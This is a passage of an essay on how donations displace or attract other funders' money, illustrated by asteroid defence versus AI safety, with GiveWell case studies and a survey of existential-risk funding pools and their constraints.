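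The last factor can also be zero. A foundation might have promised to bring the survey's budget up to $2 million whatever other people give, in which case a small gift adds nothing to it. Budolfson and Spears call this a "hidden zero", because a charity can rank highest on the other two factors while another donation to it does no good. They add that a factor might even imply harm. For example, a $50,000 gift might persuade a foundation that the survey no longer needs its $100,000 grant. The budget would then fall by $50,000, and the last factor would be −1.

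The product covers only what happens at the charity that receives the gift. The foundation may do good with the money it saves, so a product of zero does not prove that the gift was wasted.

### The neutrality result

Economists have worked out when donors would offset each other completely. Peter Warr published the central result in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended it in 1986. It concerns public goods, such as protection from asteroids, which benefit everyone no matter who pays for them. If someone redistributes money among people who already contribute to a public good, and nobody loses more than they were contributing, the contributors adjust their gifts so that the total stays the same, and so does the amount each of them spends on themselves.

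Suppose Carla gives $3,000 to an asteroid survey and Dev gives $2,000. If $1,000 passes from Carla to Dev, she cuts her gift to $2,000 and he raises his to $3,000. To see why, let *w* be Carla's wealth, *H* the amount other people give and *G* the total. Whatever total she chooses, she has

*w* + *H* − *G*

left for herself. The transfer lowers *w* by $1,000, and Dev's larger gift raises *H* by $1,000. Carla therefore faces the same choices as before and wants the same total. The same reasoning applies to Dev. It also applies if a government taxes Carla $1,000 and spends the money on the survey, because she can restore her preferred total by giving $1,000 less.

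The result assumes that donors care about the total given and their own consumption but not about who pays. Each donor must also know what the others give, take those gifts as fixed, and give enough to be able to cut back.

A gift from someone new to the cause is slightly different, because it adds to the whole group's resources. The existing donors will usually want to spend part of that gain on the cause, so they offset only part of the gift. If the only other funder would put 20 cents of each additional dollar into asteroid defence, it offsets 80 cents of each dollar the new donor gives. The foundation in the first example behaved this way.

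The result weakens further if donors get a "warm glow" from giving. If Carla enjoys supporting telescopes herself, Dev's dollar is not a perfect substitute for hers, so she will not withdraw a dollar for each one he adds. James Andreoni developed this point in 1990 to explain why donors offset each other less than the simpler theory predicts.

Fixed mandates limit where other donors can move their money. A foundation whose charter allows only asteroid work may move its grant from one telescope to another, but it can't send the money to AI safety, so a donor who cares about asteroid defence as a whole loses little. Many household donors also don't know what a charity has received from others, which may be one reason the disaster studies found no overall loss to other charities. Offsetting between causes should be greatest where a few professional funders watch the same short list of organisations.

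### What a displaced dollar is worth

Grilo's formula for the value of a restricted gift also applies between funders. If another funder offsets a share φ of a gift, and a dollar does *c*ₜ units of good in the donor's chosen cause and *c*ₐ in the funder's next-best use, each dollar given is worth

(1 − φ)*c*ₜ + φ*c*ₐ.

Suppose asteroid work does one unit of good per dollar, the foundation's next-best AI grant does 100, and φ is 0.8. A dollar given to asteroid defence is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.2 units, nearly all of it from AI safety. Someone who values only asteroid work counts the AI grant as zero, so for them the dollar is worth 0.2 units instead of 1.

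The table gives the value of a dollar at other levels of offsetting. The last column covers the case where a funder offsets a gift to AI safety by moving money to asteroid defence.

| Share offset | Gift to asteroids, for a cause-neutral donor | Gift to asteroids, for an asteroid-only donor | Gift to AI safety, for a cause-neutral donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 80.2 |
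| 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.8 | 80.2 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

A cause-neutral donor should still usually give directly to AI safety. On these figures, doing so is better whenever the shares offset in asteroid defence and AI safety add up to less than 1. For the foundation in the first example, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so a gift to either cause is worth 80.2.

Like the managers of a mixed institute, a foundation that believed AI safety did 100 times as much good per dollar as asteroid work would have no asteroid money left to withdraw. The figure of 80.2 therefore applies when the adviser is right about the two causes and the foundation either is wrong or has some other reason for funding both.

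Anyone who wants to use the formula has to estimate φ. In 2018 GiveWell estimated a chance of about 40 percent that a marginal bednet distribution would go unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation, and about 70 percent that preventive malaria medicine would go unfunded without the Malaria Consortium. If another funder would have paid the whole cost in the remaining cases, the expected values of φ are 0.6 and 0.3. GiveWell had some evidence for the bednet estimate because it could check what happened to distributions that the foundation had considered but not funded, and other funders had funded some of them. An adviser could gather similar evidence for asteroid research by checking whether applications that a large funder turned down were funded elsewhere.

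### A donor who likes only some of a fund's grants

Two funders can support the same cause and still disagree about how to spend the money. One donor to animal charities wanted to give $1,000 to a group that takes legal action on behalf of chickens, but worried that the Animal Welfare Fund, a pooled fund that also supported the group, would then give it less. The donor was enthusiastic about welfare reforms but unsure whether some of the fund's other grants did any good. The donor guessed that the fund's average grant was a third to a half as good as a donation to the legal group.

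The donor's $1,000 would be worth only a third to a half of its apparent value if the fund offset the whole gift, and two-thirds to three-quarters if it offset half. A gift might also attract money by helping the group hire people and grow until it could use larger grants.

Another forum user pointed out that the money the fund saved would probably go to a borderline applicant, not an average one. The donor accepted this, and it could make the loss larger. The fund asked about other donors on its application form, which is some evidence that it took them into account. It often covered 10 to 50 percent of a charity's budget, which leaves room for other donors but doesn't show how it would respond to a particular gift.

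The donor considered supporting a charity that the large animal funders mostly ignored. One candidate worked on humane slaughter, but perhaps only a third to a half of its work concerned chickens and fish, the animals the donor most wanted to help. Avoiding the offset this way could therefore lose as much of the gift's effect as accepting it. Less popular charities may also respond to gifts by fundraising less once they have enough money.

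### Displaced money is not lost

Hoffman argues in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism* that displaced resources should not be treated as if they vanished. Someone who doesn't get a place at medical school will do something else, and a donor who finds that you have fully funded a charity will usually give elsewhere. Since you both liked the same charity, you are probably looking for similar things, so the other donor's second choice is likely to be good too. Hoffman therefore recommends taking account of what earlier donors have given, but ignoring people who might fund the project if you don't.

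Hoffman's example is a soup kitchen in San Francisco that his mother supported without checking whether it needed more money. She told the man who ran it about a friend's art collective for women in Haiti. He asked for the contact details, because he passed the kitchen's surplus money to other charities. A gift that the kitchen did not need could go to a project she also supported.

In 2024 GiveWell assumed that displaced money from Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, would do about twice as much good as giving people cash. For the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, it assumed about four and a half times as much. GiveWell generally looked for programmes at least ten times as good as cash. On these assumptions, displaced money does between a fifth and a half as much good as the same amount spent on a programme that just meets that standard.

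Hoffman's rule works less well for the asteroid enthusiast. Hoffman thinks it would be a strange coincidence if someone shared your first choice but had a terrible second choice. Between causes, this can easily happen. A foundation may agree with the enthusiast about which telescope is best and still give its next dollar to AI research, which the enthusiast doesn't value at all. Hoffman allows that donors' values can differ but wants evidence of how much, which an enthusiast can find in an afternoon if the foundation publishes a list of its grants.

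Small donors who share a large funder's values lose little if the funder spends the displaced money on its next grant. One critic doubted that the next grant would be nearly as good. A research group spends most of its money on salaries, and once it has hired everyone worth hiring, more money may achieve little. If the funder has no comparable project elsewhere, the money it saves may stay in its endowment. A defender of small donors replied that even if returns fall sharply at some point for one group, they decline gradually across a whole community. When the community was giving about $400 million a year, another $1,000 would have done about as much good as the $1,000 before it. That reply is more convincing for a community with many projects than for asteroid research, where there may be only a few.

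Some donors want a large funder to offset their gifts by giving less. In *Coattailing and funging to learn*, Sanjay Joshi recommends a version of this to people who want to support a cause but don't know it well. They can rely on a large funder's judgement by giving where it already gives. If the funder then withdraws some of its money, its staff choose where that money goes next.

### Gifts that attract other money

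A gift can also lead other people to give more. GiveWell calls this leverage, and extends its wedding-list comparison to a couple who want cutlery for twelve. Once guests have bought six settings, another guest may decide to complete the set. GiveWell also gives an example in which it pays for a $20 million programme to treat parasitic infections, and a drug company responds by donating $3 million worth of medicine.

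Attracted money has a cost, because it would have done something else. GiveWell illustrates this with a charity that buys $5,000 worth of magic pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives. There are three ways to work out the cost of saving a life:

- Counting everyone's spending, the cost is $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 each.
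- Discounting the government's spending by half, because its alternative was half as effective, the cost is $7,500 for 1,000 lives, or $7.50 each.
- Counting only the charity's spending and subtracting the lives the government would have saved anyway, the cost is $5,000 for 750 lives, or about $6.67 each.

GiveWell used the first method in 2011 and the second from 2014 to 2016, then adopted the third. The third is the best guide for a donor because it measures counterfactual impact.

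The change mattered most for charities that work with governments and drug companies. Compared with counting all costs equally, it doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of SCI, the deworming charity, because other organisations paid about 60 percent of its programme costs. It lowered the estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation by a fifth, since GiveWell thought the foundation displaced some other funders. GiveWell conceded that these adjustments involved more guesswork than most of its analysis. They also covered only short-term responses, which left out the possibility of a government eventually taking over a programme that donors had shown to work.

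The displacement formula also covers leverage, which corresponds to a negative φ. Suppose each dollar given to asteroid defence attracts another 50 cents from a foundation that would have spent it on AI safety. With the same values as before, the dollar is worth 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −48.5. The enthusiast's dollar has increased asteroid spending by $1.50, but a cause-neutral donor should consider the result a serious loss.

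If the extra 50 cents came from NASA's budget for studying another planet, it would otherwise have done little or nothing to reduce existential risk. The gift would then be worth about 1.5, and both donors could welcome it. An enthusiast who wants to help asteroid defence without taking money from AI safety should therefore look for projects that might attract public money, such as a pilot study that an agency could later expand.

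### Projects that large funders leave alone

Donors who don't want others to offset their gifts can look for projects that large funders can't or won't support. A small donor may know a capable person who needs a few thousand dollars to change careers, a grant too small for a foundation to investigate. US law limits gifts to political candidates, so a large donor can't fund a campaign's whole budget.

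In *Stop asking "how good is this" to decide between donation opportunities*, a donation adviser says their team tries to recommend more money for each project until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar elsewhere on its list. If the team succeeds, it doesn't matter which ordinary recommendation a donor chooses, because each gift frees money for the others. Even an exceptionally good project needn't be a better choice, since the team will make sure that someone funds it anyway. The choice does matter for some projects, including urgent ones and those that limit how much each donor can give, for example to $7,000. For US political gifts, the adviser thinks a donor's first $50,000 or so a year is substantially more valuable than the rest.

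Deferring to an adviser works only if the adviser tells donors when to stop giving. One commenter described being asked to press another person for a donation late on the first day of a political fundraising drive. The organiser already knew that the drive had been very successful and that another dollar was worth much less than before, but told the commenter only afterwards. Members of the adviser's team replied that most of their fundraisers have a target, and that they stop asking once it is reached. The commenter still planned to give, but said the experience limited how far they would defer to the group.

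Another risk of looking for neglected projects is that large funders may have had good reason to reject them. Many organisations with a gap in their budgets have already applied to the obvious foundations. Hoffman notes that if you are the only person who thinks a programme is good, that is some evidence that you are wrong. A donor who favours asteroid defence should take this warning seriously if experts in the field have rejected a project, but less seriously if a foundation rejected it only out of a preference for AI safety, since the donor already knows that they disagree about causes.

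### Waiting for someone else to pay

Donors who know that others will fill a charity's funding gap have a reason to hold back. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who each want to support a charity and are each willing to fill its whole funding gap. If either learns that the other intends to fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to conceal their plans and wait. As the EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* notes, both may end up giving to their second choices, leaving the charity they both preferred with nothing.

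The asteroid enthusiast and the foundation may each want the other to pay for a telescope. The enthusiast could then fund a second asteroid project, while the foundation could spend more on AI safety. A cause-neutral observer should prefer that the enthusiast pay, because the foundation's money can move to AI safety and the enthusiast's can't. But if the telescope needs the money by a certain date and both donors wait too long, it will go unfunded.

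GiveWell thought Alice and Bob should be honest with each other and pay half each. It faced a real version of the problem in 2014, when a donor revealed a plan to give $1 million to SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor preferred a limit of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on the donor's plan, it would have recommended that other donors give SCI $1 million less, and SCI would have raised about $6.3 million with or without the donor's gift. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million.

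GiveWell set the target halfway between the two, at $6.8 million. The donor's $1 million added about $500,000 to SCI's income, so φ was 0.5. One commenter preferred a formula that would have set the target at $6.52 million, so the gift would have added only about $220,000. GiveWell compromised because, if it had offset the whole gift, this donor and others would have learned not to share their plans.

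Michelle Hutchinson, another commenter, suggested that Alice and Bob might do better still if one of them funded the whole gap and they chose the next-best charity together. She acknowledged that this would suit donors with similar values. The enthusiast and the foundation would not agree on a second charity, so an even split is more realistic for them.

### Announcing first and splitting the gap

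A large funder can reduce the incentive to wait by committing early. Good Ventures, a foundation that GiveWell advised, was expected to give slightly more to GiveWell's top charities in 2014 than all individual donors combined. It could have waited until January and then brought every charity up to its target, but each individual gift would then have supported GiveWell's overall plan rather than the charity the donor had chosen. Instead, Good Ventures announced its grants before the December giving season. GiveWell was much more willing to offset gifts to a charity that had received as much as it could productively use than gifts that merely departed from its recommended allocation.

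The following year GiveWell considered how Good Ventures should respond to other donors in general. It could offset their gifts, match them or pay a fixed share of each charity's funding gap. GiveWell chose the fixed share and proposed that Good Ventures cover half. If Good Ventures filled every gap, GiveWell would have no reason to recommend those charities to the public, and they might lose tens of millions of dollars a year from individuals.

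Hoffman objected that the policy left good work undone. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a child's life for about $3,500, and Good Ventures had the money to save more children. In a reply quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, the funder accepted that fully funding the top charities would have put the foundation's own dollars to slightly better use. But it guessed that this gain would have been smaller than the loss from displacing individual donors, who would have done less good with their money elsewhere. The two sides disagreed about *c*ₐ, this time for small donors. Hoffman expected these donors to find other good causes, whereas the funder thought it had a good sense of where most of their money would go.

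If a foundation pays for a whole asteroid survey, enthusiasts who would have paid for part of it may spend the money on themselves instead, and few of them will give it to AI safety. A foundation that can fund either cause therefore has good reason to leave some of the funding for asteroid defence to donors who will support no other cause.

Even a fixed share doesn't prevent offsetting for long. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging when gaps carry over across years* (2016), also by Shulman, points out that a dollar given this year may reduce the gap a foundation sees next year. Suppose the foundation always pays half the gap and any unfilled part carries over in full. An additional $100 from a small donor makes next year's gap $100 smaller, so the foundation gives $50 less. That leaves the gap $50 smaller in the year after, so the foundation gives $25 less, and so on.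 The reductions add up to

50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = $100,

and the foundation eventually offsets the whole gift. If only half of any unfilled gap carried over from year to year, the total would be about $33. A one-time opportunity, such as an instrument that must be ready for a particular launch, leaves little to carry over. An enthusiast who wants to add to asteroid work should therefore prefer such a project to a research group's regular salaries, if the two are otherwise equally good.

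### Coordinating without a negotiation

Most donors give too little to negotiate with a foundation. *Philanthropic coordination* describes Ben Todd's proposal that people give to any charity they think is among the best their community should fund, without trying to guess who else will pay. Another suggestion on the same forum is to split a gift in the proportions that would produce the best result if all like-minded donors did the same. If 1,000 people each had $1,000 and agreed that two charities should receive $700,000 and $300,000, each person would give $700 to the first and $300 to the second. Nobody would have to wait for others to give, and the first charity wouldn't receive all the money.

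Pooled funds are another solution. Longview Philanthropy's *Should you donate through funds?* (2025) argues that they can solve coordination problems by combining donors' resources, and that professional grantmakers can spend more time than individuals finding and checking projects. Cause-neutral donors give up little by joining a fund whose managers they trust. The asteroid enthusiast would do better with a fund that can support only asteroid work, although a foundation that supports both causes could still give less to the projects the fund chose.

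Enthusiasts with enough money can negotiate with the foundation directly. They could offer to pay half the cost of a telescope if the foundation pays the rest, and also ask it to commit to a sum for the following year. The foundation might refuse, since it would prefer them to pay for everything. But if it would otherwise have funded the whole telescope, the agreement saves it half the cost, and the enthusiasts at least know how much their money will add before they give it.

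## Which existential-risk funds can move between causes

People can negotiate over asteroid and AI funding only if one funder pays for both, and few funders do. Governments pay for nearly all planetary defence under laws that tie the money to particular programmes. The largest private funder of AI safety does not list asteroids among its main areas.

### Planetary defence at NASA

For fiscal year 2026, NASA (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence. All but about $38 million of this was for the NEO Surveyor telescope, which eventually received $300 million. Under NASA's plan, planetary defence funding would rise to $346.3 million in 2027 and then fall to $81 million in 2028 as spending on the telescope drops. The plan does not reserve the savings for other work against existential risk.

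Planetary defence sits within NASA's Planetary Science Division, so it competes for funding most directly with missions to other planets. Congress gave the division $2.54 billion for 2026, according to The Planetary Society. That included $99 million for DAVINCI and $36.1 million for VERITAS, two Venus missions that the White House had wanted to cancel.

The U.S. Congress's spending act limits how far NASA can depart from these amounts. NASA may transfer up to 10 percent of one of its appropriations to another, as long as transfers don't increase any appropriation by more than 20 percent. It received $7.25 billion for science, so at most $725 million of that could go to, say, human spaceflight. It must also give Congress 30 days' notice before it cuts a programme by 5 percent, which for the telescope would be $15 million. The act bars transfers to other agencies unless an appropriations act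 allows them. The statement accompanying the act gives more detailed instructions for individual programmes, and Congress made those legally binding too, as The Planetary Society explains.

Outsiders may wait a long time to learn how NASA has divided its money. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) notes that NASA released its 2025 spending plan in March 2026, almost six months after that fiscal year ended. A donor could face a similar wait to find out whether NASA had cut its own support for a project in response to a private gift.

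Asteroid and AI work compete for money in Congress, where the same $78 billion spending act funds both NASA and NIST, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. NIST (2026) puts the budget of its AI testing centre at $11 million, about 4 percent of what the telescope received. The White House proposed raising the centre's budget to $28 million in 2027, an increase equal to less than 6 percent of the telescope's money.

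A cut to asteroid work would not necessarily pay for AI testing. The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's planetary science budget by $665.3 million but increase its human exploration budget by $730.9 million. It would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million while expanding NIST's AI centre. AI testing therefore competes for money at least as directly with other NIST research as with asteroid surveys.

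House appropriators rejected the overall cut to NASA but favoured human spaceflight. Their bill would keep NASA's total at $24.4 billion while giving science $1.3 billion less than in 2026 (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). A Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA on 12 November (*Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026). Legislators still had to reconcile the two proposals, so they could change how much went to each programme.

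### Planetary defence in Europe

In November 2025, the European Space Agency's member states committed €955 million over three years to its Space Safety programme. This was a 30 percent increase and more than the agency had requested, according to ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025). The money will help pay for Ramses, a joint mission with Japan to the asteroid Apophis as it passes Earth. It will also pay for a space weather observatory and work on removing debris from orbit, according to Space Daily, so only part of the money is for asteroids.

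Space Safety accounts for about 4 percent of the €22.3 billion that the European Space Agency secured from its members (ESA, 2025). Governments commit money specifically to this programme, which does not cover AI safety. A government could spend less on Space Safety and more on AI research at home, but only through its own national budget.

### Asteroid donors and the Sentinel telescope

In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a charity, announced that it would use donations to fund Sentinel, a space telescope for finding asteroids. It needed about $450 million to build and operate the telescope, but donations fell far short. In 2015 NASA ended an agreement to support the mission because B612 had missed its deadlines. B612 later dropped Sentinel and turned to cheaper work, including software that finds asteroids in existing images. Taxpayers are now paying for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope with much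 the same purpose.

This failure suggests that private donors are a small source of money for asteroid work, at least for a project on this scale. It doesn't show what the people who declined to give did with their money. Some may have expected NASA to pay for a telescope eventually, which it did.

The B612 Foundation works only on asteroids. Its donors could give elsewhere, but if Yudkowsky was right about them, they won't choose AI safety. Even if they all did, most funding for asteroid defence would be unaffected, because it comes from taxes.

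### Foundations and pooled funds

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017; page since updated). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving made more than $1 billion in grants in 2025, according to Causeartist's directory entry *Coefficient Giving*. That total includes grants for global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and AI safety.

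Coefficient Giving divides its work among 13 funds, each of which covers one area and pools money from several donors, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*. A donor to the AI fund has therefore chosen a cause before the grantmakers choose a project. Causes compete for money when donors decide how much to put into each fund. Asteroid defence is not among the main areas, so an extra dollar for AI safety is more likely to be diverted from pandemic prevention or malaria research than from asteroid defence.

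The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations for work on global catastrophic risks, so its managers could weigh an asteroid proposal against an AI proposal. But in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) writes that the fund is "very focused" on AI in practice. He also writes that its managers tend to spend about an hour on each grant, which leaves little time to compare unfamiliar causes.

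The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has a broad purpose but gives mostly to work on AI. Tallinn could decide to support asteroid surveys without permission from a court or legislature.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs funds for single causes and a broader fund that can move money between AI, biological and nuclear risks. Asteroids are outside the broader fund's main areas. Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Its fund for global catastrophic risks can also move money between causes, and its researchers have studied asteroid deflection.

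Unless these funds actually support asteroid work, a private gift to B612 frees none of their money for AI.

### Money from AI companies

Founders of AI companies may soon have far more to give than most of these funds. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The value of those pledges depends on the company's share price. A pledge to give away a share of one's wealth also leaves the choice of cause open, so until a founder decides, an asteroid charity, an AI safety group and a malaria programme can all compete for the money.

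Some AI safety groups might not want money from the founders of AI companies. A group that campaigns against those companies could find it awkward to depend on that money, and the founders might prefer to fund the group's opponents.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. Its board can move money between those two areas, but the commitment doesn't cover asteroid defence.

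Some AI safety donors might not move their money if asteroid defence turned out to be more promising, though Yudkowsky mentioned this reluctance only in asteroid donors. People whose fortunes come from AI may be as attached to it as asteroid enthusiasts are to telescopes. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's early funding to a small group of private donors. One of them, Peter Thiel, was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

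### What a large funder's exclusions leave behind

When a large funder refuses to support some kinds of work, this can help small donors who want to fund that work. Suppose a foundation pays for every project that does at least 10 units of good per dollar. One research area has four projects, worth 40, 25, 12 and 6 units per dollar. While the foundation supports the area, only the project worth 6 still needs money. If the foundation stops funding the area, a small donor can fund the project worth 40 instead. The foundation also won't offset the gift, so the foundation's share in the displacement formula is zero.

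Similarly, in 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy told other funders to expect better opportunities at the margin as a result. A commenter listed the exclusions they knew of, including wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and research into whether digital minds could matter morally.

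Good Ventures' decision to withdraw from some areas did not move money from animals to AI. A commenter explained to a reader who had complained about such a shift that the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and that money from the excluded projects would go to other farm animal work. The money stayed within the same broad cause, but its withdrawal left outside donors with better options in the excluded areas.

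Small donors need to know why a funder has excluded a project, because it may simply be a bad project. Moskovitz gave other reasons for dropping some work. He said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he couldn't escape responsibility for the groups he funded, even though he couldn't know them all. He preferred to "leave potential value on the table". Few of these concerns might apply to another donor, so work that Moskovitz dropped because of them could still be an excellent opportunity for that donor.

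Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, thought the exclusions would do more harm than this account suggests. He described them as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions, and said that his organisation apparently couldn't receive grants even though it works on AI safety. He also argued that some of the excluded work had drawn Tallinn and other large donors to the field, so losing it could reduce total donations. Moskovitz doubted this and thought the movement had been growing less attractive to other funders, but neither had figures to settle the question.

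Another commenter worried that new funders would be less careful about projects that might damage the reputation of AI safety work. If so, some of the opportunities Good Ventures left behind would be worth less than they appear, because the harm would fall on other groups. Moskovitz replied that spreading grants across several funders sometimes reduces some of these risks.

Exclusions can also end. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider more proposals, case by case, in right-of-centre AI policy and research on humanity's long-term future. While the exclusion on digital minds lasted, donors to that work faced little risk that Good Ventures would offset their gifts, but the risk returned when the exclusion ended.

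Some donors treat a large funder's support for a group as a reason not to donate to it. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens generally avoids groups that Open Philanthropy has funded because he is 80 percent confident that it has bad judgement on AI policy, though he accepts that these groups may still need money. He doesn't mind replacing money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since he generally likes its grants. If donations freed money at both funders, Dickens would expect the Survival and Flourishing Fund to do more good with it, even if both spent it on AI.

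Asteroid defence doesn't offer small donors the same advantage, because governments have already paid for the most valuable searches. In the example, these are the projects worth 40, 25 and 12. This is true even though large private funders mostly don't fund asteroid defence.

### One threshold for different donors

Funders sometimes set a maximum price they will pay to reduce existential risk. Sempere reviewed several such thresholds for the charity evaluator SoGive, a few years before publishing the review on the EA Forum in July 2026. He measured prices in dollars per basis point, where one basis point is a 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk.

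Some earlier thresholds differ because they apply to different decisions. Open Philanthropy once estimated that preventing a catastrophe was worth $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Sempere thinks this was the price at which reducing existential risk would still beat global health programmes, so it could help a donor choose between those two causes. A donor who has already decided to reduce existential risk should look for the cheapest reduction available, which could cost far less. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. A pair may be worth $6,000 to him, but he shouldn't pay that much if an excellent pair costs less than $500.

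For donors who have chosen existential risk, he proposes three thresholds:

- **About $5.4 million per basis point.** Sempere assumes that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion for existential risk and that the total risk is 7 to 30 percent. With $9 billion and a risk of 18 percent, or 1,800 basis points, spending everything to remove all the risk would cost $5 million per basis point. He thinks funders should be eager to support anything cheaper than this threshold.
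- **About $27 million per basis point.** This is his median estimate for technical AI safety research. He based it on the field's size, its costs and the total risk it might have reduced. A donor who finds a better price elsewhere should take it.
- **About $3 billion per basis point.** Sempere imagines 10 to 100 million people working for decades to reduce a certain catastrophe to zero risk. He thinks a project that costs more than this per basis point is either grossly inefficient or a case of Pascal's mugging.

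The AI safety figure is especially uncertain. The median is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion, because cases in which the field achieved almost nothing have enormous costs per basis point. Averaging the risk that $1 million removes instead gives 0.136 basis points, or about $7.4 million per basis point. A donor trying to maximise expected risk reduction should use the $7.4 million figure. That figure still leaves out possible harm, because Sempere modelled only the benefits of AI safety research. SoGive added that the field might have reduced more risk than he assumed, at a higher cost per person.

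Sempere's threshold of $5.4 million per basis point is based on a single pool of money that can pay for any reduction in risk. If $1 billion of the $9 billion could go only to asteroid work, the other $8 billion would have to cover almost all of the 1,800 basis points, at about $4.4 million each. Ord estimates the whole asteroid risk at only a hundredth of a basis point, so even eliminating it with the $1 billion would cost $100 billion per basis point. Asteroid donors who applied Sempere's threshold would therefore fund nothing, and their money would reduce no risk.

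Sempere recognises part of this problem, noting that the AI safety threshold depends on the donor's preferences and would need to change if another billionaire fully funded the field. The $5.4 million threshold also depends on how much money is available. If new wealth from AI companies increased the pool from $9 billion to $90 billion, the price in the simple calculation would rise from $5 million to $50 million per basis point. The price would rise only if the new money could go wherever it reduced the most risk, so another $81 billion for health research would not affect it.

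The $3 billion limit is still useful to a donor who will fund only asteroid work. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, searching for the remaining giant asteroids would cost about $36 quadrillion per basis point, or about 12 million times the limit. By that measure, preventing human extinction isn't a convincing reason to pay for the search.

### The pools compared

The amounts below cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be added together. For most of the private funds, asteroid defence is either outside their usual causes or something their managers seldom choose to fund.

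| Pool | Size | Permitted causes | Who can change them | Do asteroid and AI work compete for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA planetary defence | $304.2 million requested for 2026; Congress gave the telescope alone $300 million | Finding, studying and deflecting asteroids and comets | Congress | Only when Congress writes the budget |
| NIST's AI centre | $11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | AI testing and standards | Congress | Only when Congress writes the budget |
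| ESA Space Safety | €955 million over three years | Asteroids, space weather and orbital debris | Member states | Only in national budgets |
| B612 Foundation | Far less than the $450 million Sentinel needed | Asteroids | Its board, within the law on restricted gifts | No, unless its donors would consider AI |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion in 2025, across all causes | 13 areas, including AI safety | Its leaders and donors, especially Good Ventures | Rarely, as asteroids are not a main area |
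| Long-Term Future Fund | Much smaller than Coefficient Giving | Global catastrophic risks, mostly AI in practice | Its managers, within the fund's stated purpose | Yes, if someone proposes asteroid work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Humanity's long-term survival, mostly AI in practice | Tallinn and the fund's other donors | Yes, if the donors are interested |
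| Longview's multi-risk fund | Depends on donations | AI, biological and nuclear risks | Longview, within the terms it gives donors | No, under its present focus |
| Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund | Depends on donations | Several global catastrophic risks | Its managers, within the fund's stated purpose | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion commitment | Health and protection against AI risks | Its board | No, under the present commitment |
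| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80 percent of each founder's equity | Open until each founder chooses | Each founder | Yes, until the founder chooses a cause |
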